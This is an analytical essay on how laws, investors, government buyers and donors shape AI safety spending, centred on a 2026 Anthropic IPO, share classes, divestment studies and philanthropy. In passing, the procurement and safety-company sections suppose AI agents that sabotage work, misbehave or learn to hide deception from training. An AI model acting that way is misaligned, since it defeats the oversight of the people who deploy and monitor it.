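Stricter rules can slow the use of AI, and in Tsoy's model very strict ones can lead companies to stop using it. If a delayed model would have helped doctors diagnose diseases, the delay harms patients. This is a good reason to avoid strict rules for minor risks, but a weak objection to the current state laws, which cost developers so little that they are unlikely to delay a release.

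Good evidence of safety can also speed adoption. A bank that can't judge a model for itself may buy it once an insurer is willing to cover losses from its mistakes. A serious accident could slow adoption far more than a testing rule would. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its nuclear reactors for several years, including those that weren't involved in the accident.

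An insurance premium of $120 million a year is affordable for Anthropic but would ruin most startups, which is why Trout would require insurance only from developers at the frontier, or scale the cover to a company's activity. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) studied what happened when Texas required oil and gas producers to provide financial security for environmental damage. About 6% of producers left the market immediately. They were mostly small and more likely to have poor environmental records. Pollution fell sharply afterward. Small AI developers don't necessarily have worse safety records than large ones, so losing them might reduce competition without making AI any safer.

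Separate state laws would burden small companies more than large ones, because each law requires its own legal advice. New York reduced this problem by copying much of the text of California's law, including its $500 million revenue threshold. California will also let developers follow equivalent federal rules for reporting incidents if the state approves those rules.

The revenue threshold exempts nearly all startups, but it could also exempt a dangerous model. California's legislators noted in the law that smaller companies may eventually pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need new legislation. Since the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling, a company with $100 million in revenue could soon train a model as capable as those that worried legislators in 2025.

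## Can investors, customers and donors redirect capital?

Donors who own shares in AI companies could probably move far more money to safety research than investors who refuse to buy those shares. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away stock worth more than $100 billion at the price of the company's 2026 public offering, though the pledges don't reserve any of it for safety. Boycotts barely change what a company pays to raise money, and outside shareholders can't win a vote at most frontier developers. Governments have more leverage as customers, because they can demand evidence of safety before they buy a model. The main danger of relying on AI fortunes is that researchers come to depend on the companies they study.

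### Refusing to buy shares

An investor who wants AI companies to spend more on safety can refuse to buy their shares, vote the shares it owns, press for disclosure, or back companies that sell safety tools. Refusing to buy is the simplest option, but there is little evidence that it works. When a pension fund sells its Microsoft shares, another investor buys them, and Microsoft's cash does not change. The sale hurts Microsoft only if it lowers the share price enough to raise its cost of capital, the return it must offer to attract new money.

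*The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) estimates how much American companies' cost of capital rises when socially conscious investors avoid their shares. These investors hold less than 2% of the country's stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of companies. The shares they avoid rise and fall almost in step with the rest of the market, so other investors need only a tiny discount to buy them. The estimated increase in the cost of capital is 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point. On the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in its offering, that would be about $3.6 million a year, less than the company spent on compute every two hours in early 2026.

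In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*, Berk says that using a trade group's much larger count of socially conscious investors raises the estimate to only 8 basis points. He and van Binsbergen calculate that these investors would need more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect. They also found that share prices changed little when companies joined or left a well-known social index.

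Other researchers have found larger effects. In one study, managers of heavily polluting companies believed that their cost of capital had risen by 2.6 percentage points relative to cleaner companies between 2016 and 2021. That is almost 600 times Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate. The managers may have been wrong about the market, but they base their investment decisions on their beliefs.

A boycott of frontier developers could work better than the average boycott because OpenAI and Anthropic sell new shares to pay for their growth. If nobody bought the shares, the companies would have less to spend. But Berk and van Binsbergen point out that when a project looks profitable, other investors replace those who refuse. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*, warns that the orders were nonbinding and padded. Even if half were padding, Anthropic could have lost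 more than two-thirds of the remaining demand and still sold every share.

### What costlier money does to a company

A boycott that succeeds in raising polluting companies' financing costs could make them dirtier. Hartzmark and Shue (2023), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, found that polluting companies' emissions per dollar of revenue rose considerably when financing became more expensive or they got into financial trouble. Clean companies' emissions barely changed when financing became cheaper, because they had little pollution left to cut.

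They compare Travelers, an insurer, with Martin Marietta, which makes building materials and emits about 1,000 times as much carbon per dollar of revenue. Eliminating Travelers' emissions would have the same effect as cutting Martin Marietta's by about 0.1%. Yet many sustainable funds buy Travelers and avoid Martin Marietta.

Polluters respond this way because a higher cost of capital makes distant benefits worth less. The same could happen to safety research. A project might cost a developer $40 million now and save it $100 million in ten years. At an 8% cost of capital, the saving is worth $46 million today, so the project goes ahead. At 12%, it is worth $32 million, and the developer cancels the project. The higher rate would barely reduce the value of revenue from a model released next month.

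But the comparison has two weaknesses. First, building the next generation of models is also a long-term investment, so higher financing costs could reduce capabilities research too. Second, Hartzmark and Shue measure pollution per unit of output, whereas the danger from AI may depend more on how capable the best models become. If a boycott halved what OpenAI and Anthropic could spend on compute, it might reduce the danger even if safety's share of their budgets fell. Hartzmark and Shue likewise accept that a large enough rise in financing costs would serve investors who want polluting industries to shrink. But Google and Meta could keep funding their models from advertising income and take the lead.

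Hartzmark and Shue also found that sustainable investors reward percentage improvements, which favors companies that had little to improve. An AI fund could make the same mistake. A startup that doubled a $1 million safety budget would add $1 million, while OpenAI would add about $190 million by doubling safety from 1% to 2% of its 2025 research spending.

### Anthropic's public offering

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 gave investors an unusually clear chance to object to a frontier developer's conduct. In its prospectus, the company warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, who helps oversee the city's pension funds, urged the company to pause the offering until it had dealt with concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks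 Before IPO*. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, urged caution. 东方财富网 (2026) reported in *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* that officials in five Democratic-led states had asked Anthropic to reconcile its warnings with its plan to list.

The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) lists signatories who seldom agree about AI, including the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the safety campaigner Max Tegmark and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to move as fast as possible. The organizers also objected that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments in February to pause development and had lobbied to weaken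 safety bills.

Anthropic says it has tried to start a "race to the top on safety", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its rivals have to compete on safety too. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, quotes a spokesperson who said the company remained true to that vision. There is some evidence of such a race. Anthropic published a framework for handling dangerous capabilities in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within about eight months. But by the same logic, rivals have less to match now that Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause. Outsiders also cannot check whether the race has raised safety budgets.

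Investors bought the shares anyway. Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*, reported that Anthropic raised the offering from 825 million shares to 980 million and priced them at $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78. One investment chief who stayed away called the valuation "too rich for our tastes", an objection that a lower price would remove.

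### Who controls Anthropic

The people who bought those shares got almost no say in how the company spends its money. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of stock, four of which matter most here.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | At most 49.9% in total, however many shares exist | Yes |
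| F (one share) | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% on almost everything | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Unless most of the founders agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the votes of the public's shares. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

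The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's main attempt to give someone other than investors power over the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company. It is legally a purpose trust, which serves a goal instead of particular beneficiaries, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trustees receive advance notice of certain major decisions. One seat is empty, and the others belong to Neil Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Richard Fontaine of a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

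The trust could replace directors who neglected safety, but it doesn't set research budgets, and Anthropic can amend the trust's powers. The structure makes it harder for shareholders to cut safety spending for quicker profits, but also harder for them to press the founders to spend more on safety. Investors don't seem to mind such arrangements. Lichtenberg cites data showing that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market.

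### Shareholder votes and disclosure

Shareholders at large technology companies have voted on several AI proposals since 2023. The table gives approximate support for some of the best-known, all of which failed.

| Company and meeting | What the proposal requested | Votes in favor |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 21% |
| Apple, February 2024 | Report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 38% |
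| Meta, May 2024 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 17% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | Board committee to oversee AI | 10% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on where its AI training data comes from | 36% |

Meta's 17% result understates support among shareholders other than Mark Zuckerberg. He controls about 61% of the company's votes, so the 17% is more than two-fifths of the rest, and no proposal can pass without him. Alphabet's two founders hold a little over half of its votes, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the company's board. Of the companies that pay for most frontier AI, only Microsoft and Amazon could lose a vote to ordinary shareholders.

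Such votes are usually advisory, but companies sometimes respond to them, especially when support exceeds about a third of the vote. None of the proposals in the table included a request for the company to disclose its spending on safety research. Such a request, based on a common definition of safety research, would cost a company little to meet and would be useful to outsiders.

Some large investors already want companies to disclose more about their AI. *NY Common joins allocator push on company AI transparency* (2026) describes efforts by New York's state pension fund and Railpen, which manages British railway workers' pensions. Norway's sovereign wealth fund said in 2023 that companies should be able to explain how their AI systems were designed, trained and tested. These requests cover any company that uses AI, so a bank's hiring software may get as much attention as a frontier developer's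 tests for deception.

Securities law leaves another gap because it only requires companies to disclose what could hurt their investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI companies should produce a second prospectus on the risks to everyone else. Shareholders could ask for one, but only a law could make every developer publish one.

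### Governments as customers

A customer can refuse to buy a model until the developer provides evidence that it is safe. Most businesses care about everyday errors, so governments are the buyers most likely to ask about catastrophic risks. They could require results from an evaluator they choose, evidence that monitoring catches sabotage by AI agents, and prompt reports of incidents.

If a contract would earn a developer $50 million in profit and the required tests cost $5 million, the developer would pay for the tests. Other customers would benefit too, since the developer sells much the same model to everyone. If the model failed the tests, the developer would also have a reason to fund research on fixing it.

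The American government already sets conditions on the technology it buys. Under a program called FedRAMP, a cloud service generally has to pass a standard security review before federal agencies can use it. In 2025 the White House told agencies to buy only language models that met its standards for truthfulness and political neutrality. Agencies could add a condition about dangerous capabilities in the same way, without waiting for Congress to regulate the whole industry.

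Government contracts are small next to the developers' other sales. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. $200 million is just over 1% of what Anthropic sold in the first half of 2026. But OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 in 2025, so they evidently value government customers for more than immediate revenue. An approved supplier may find it easier to sell to hospitals and banks.

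A government can also use its buying power against a developer's safeguards. In early 2026 the Defense Department pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the department labeled it a supply-chain risk. A purchasing rule would be harder to misuse if an independent technical body wrote it and it applied equally to every supplier. In the US, the natural candidate to write it is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would need more than its $10 million appropriation to judge evidence from every developer. Even a good rule would have little effect on models that developers keep for their own research, because those models aren't sold.

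### Companies that sell safety

Investors can also put money into businesses whose product is safety. Halcyon Futures, which funds new safety and security organizations, offers venture investments of up to $5 million and sometimes much more. According to Manifund, Halcyon has helped launch 30 organizations and companies, which have since raised $500 million. Ordinary venture capitalists have also invested in safety businesses. In 2025, Goodfire, an interpretability company, raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic, and Irregular, which tests models for security risks, raised $80 million.

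These companies can sell research if a customer can use the result and a competitor can't simply copy it. A tool that catches misbehaving AI agents is a good example. If 50 banks each paid $500,000 for it, the $25 million in revenue would more than cover a development cost of $10 million. Testing services, security software and audits for insurers could also pay for themselves.

A company would find it much harder to sell the discovery that a popular training method only teaches models to hide deception, because developers could use the finding for free once the company published it. If the company kept it secret, most models would stay unsafe. Theoretical alignment work and research on systems that don't exist yet have the same problem, so grants will probably have to keep funding this kind of research.

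Berk and van Binsbergen's argument about replacement also applies to safety companies. A fund that demands ordinary profits will mostly back companies that someone else would have financed. It adds more if it acts partly as a donor and accepts lower returns, for example by backing a monitoring tool that is expected to repay only 70 cents per dollar invested but would protect many people who never buy it.

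### How AI fortunes become grants

When the price of AI shares rises, the people and foundations that own them become richer, but this does not by itself fund research. The wealth reaches a laboratory only after an owner donates or sells shares and a grantmaker chooses a project.

The OpenAI Foundation is the largest example so far. It held about 26% of OpenAI after the company's restructuring in October 2025, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", its name for helping society cope with the risks of AI. In spring 2026, Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion within a year across these two programs, as well as jobs and community groups.

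Very little of this is identifiably for safety research.

| OpenAI Foundation money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Stake in OpenAI, October 2025 | about $130 billion |
| Commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience | $25 billion |
| Planned spending within a year, all programs | at least $1 billion |
| AI resilience grants it was finalizing in June 2026 | more than $130 million |
| Part of those grants for model safety | no published figure |

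Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* divides the resilience program among biological threats, cybersecurity, young people and model safety, which includes independent testing and alignment research. If the foundation split the $130 million equally, model safety would get about $33 million, less than half the annual budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. The first $1 billion may also take longer to arrive than it sounds, because the foundation counts approved grant agreements toward its goal. Manifund cites a September report that the foundation had approved more than $750 million in agreements across all its programs but paid out only about $200 million.

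Anthropic's founders could eventually give more. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The pledges total about $112 billion. Anthropic has also put about 5% of the company, worth about $70 billion at the same price, into its Public Benefit Fund.

If the founders gave their $112 billion to private foundations, American law would generally require the foundations to spend at least 5% a year, or $5.6 billion. If a tenth of that went to safety research, the field would get $560 million a year, near the low end of what technical safety research could probably use well by the end of 2027. But the founders might give much less than a tenth to safety, or take decades to give anything.

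The value of such gifts also depends on the share price. If a serious AI accident halved the value of Anthropic and OpenAI, foundations that still held their shares would have half as much to spend just as the need for safety research became obvious. They could avoid this by selling early and holding other assets, but they would miss any later gains.

### Taking money from the companies under study

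A foundation that owns AI shares has a financial reason to prefer good news about AI. If a safety study lowered OpenAI's value by 1%, a stake worth $130 billion would lose $1.3 billion, ten times the resilience grants that the OpenAI Foundation was finalizing in June. The foundation's staff might still fund the study, but researchers who hope for another grant could avoid such studies without anyone asking them to.

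Medicine offers some evidence on how much a funder's interests matter. Andreas Lundh and colleagues, in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), found that studies of drugs and medical devices were about a third more likely to reach favorable conclusions when the manufacturer had sponsored them. Manufacturers usually have more control over the trials they sponsor than a distant foundation would have over the research it funds, so funder bias in AI safety research could be smaller.

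Safety donors had ties to AI companies long before the OpenAI Foundation made its first grant. Anthropic's first large funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million from investors including Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the organization now called Macroscopic. All four now back major safety funders. Some may have since sold or given away their shares, and profits from early investments can pay for research that embarrasses the company. Still, a grantee who wants to criticize Anthropic will find few large funders with no past connection to it.

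Coefficient Giving adopted a policy in October 2026 to limit the problem. When it or Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, invests in AI or biosecurity companies, the equity goes by default to the Against Malaria Foundation. They therefore gain nothing if policies they support make those companies more valuable. The charity says Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

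The policy could leave less money for safety research. If a $10 million investment in a monitoring company grew to $100 million, the gain would go to mosquito nets, and Coefficient Giving would need other money for its next safety grant. That seems a reasonable tradeoff while the organization has more money than people to spend it. The policy doesn't remove other ties, such as friendships or the hope of a job at an AI developer.

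The Astralis Foundation is stricter and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. This lets it fund their critics without raising much suspicion about its motives, but it turns away many of the people with the most to give. The $60 million it had raised by August is roughly 0.05% of what Anthropic's founders have pledged.

Researchers could accept AI money more safely if donors gave up control of it. Donors could sell their AI shares, put the cash into an independent fund and let outside reviewers choose the projects, as the Alignment Project already does with companies' contributions. Grants lasting five years or more, with a guaranteed right to publish, would make it less risky to report unfavorable findings. Researchers who study unreleased models would still partly depend on the developer, which decides who gets access.
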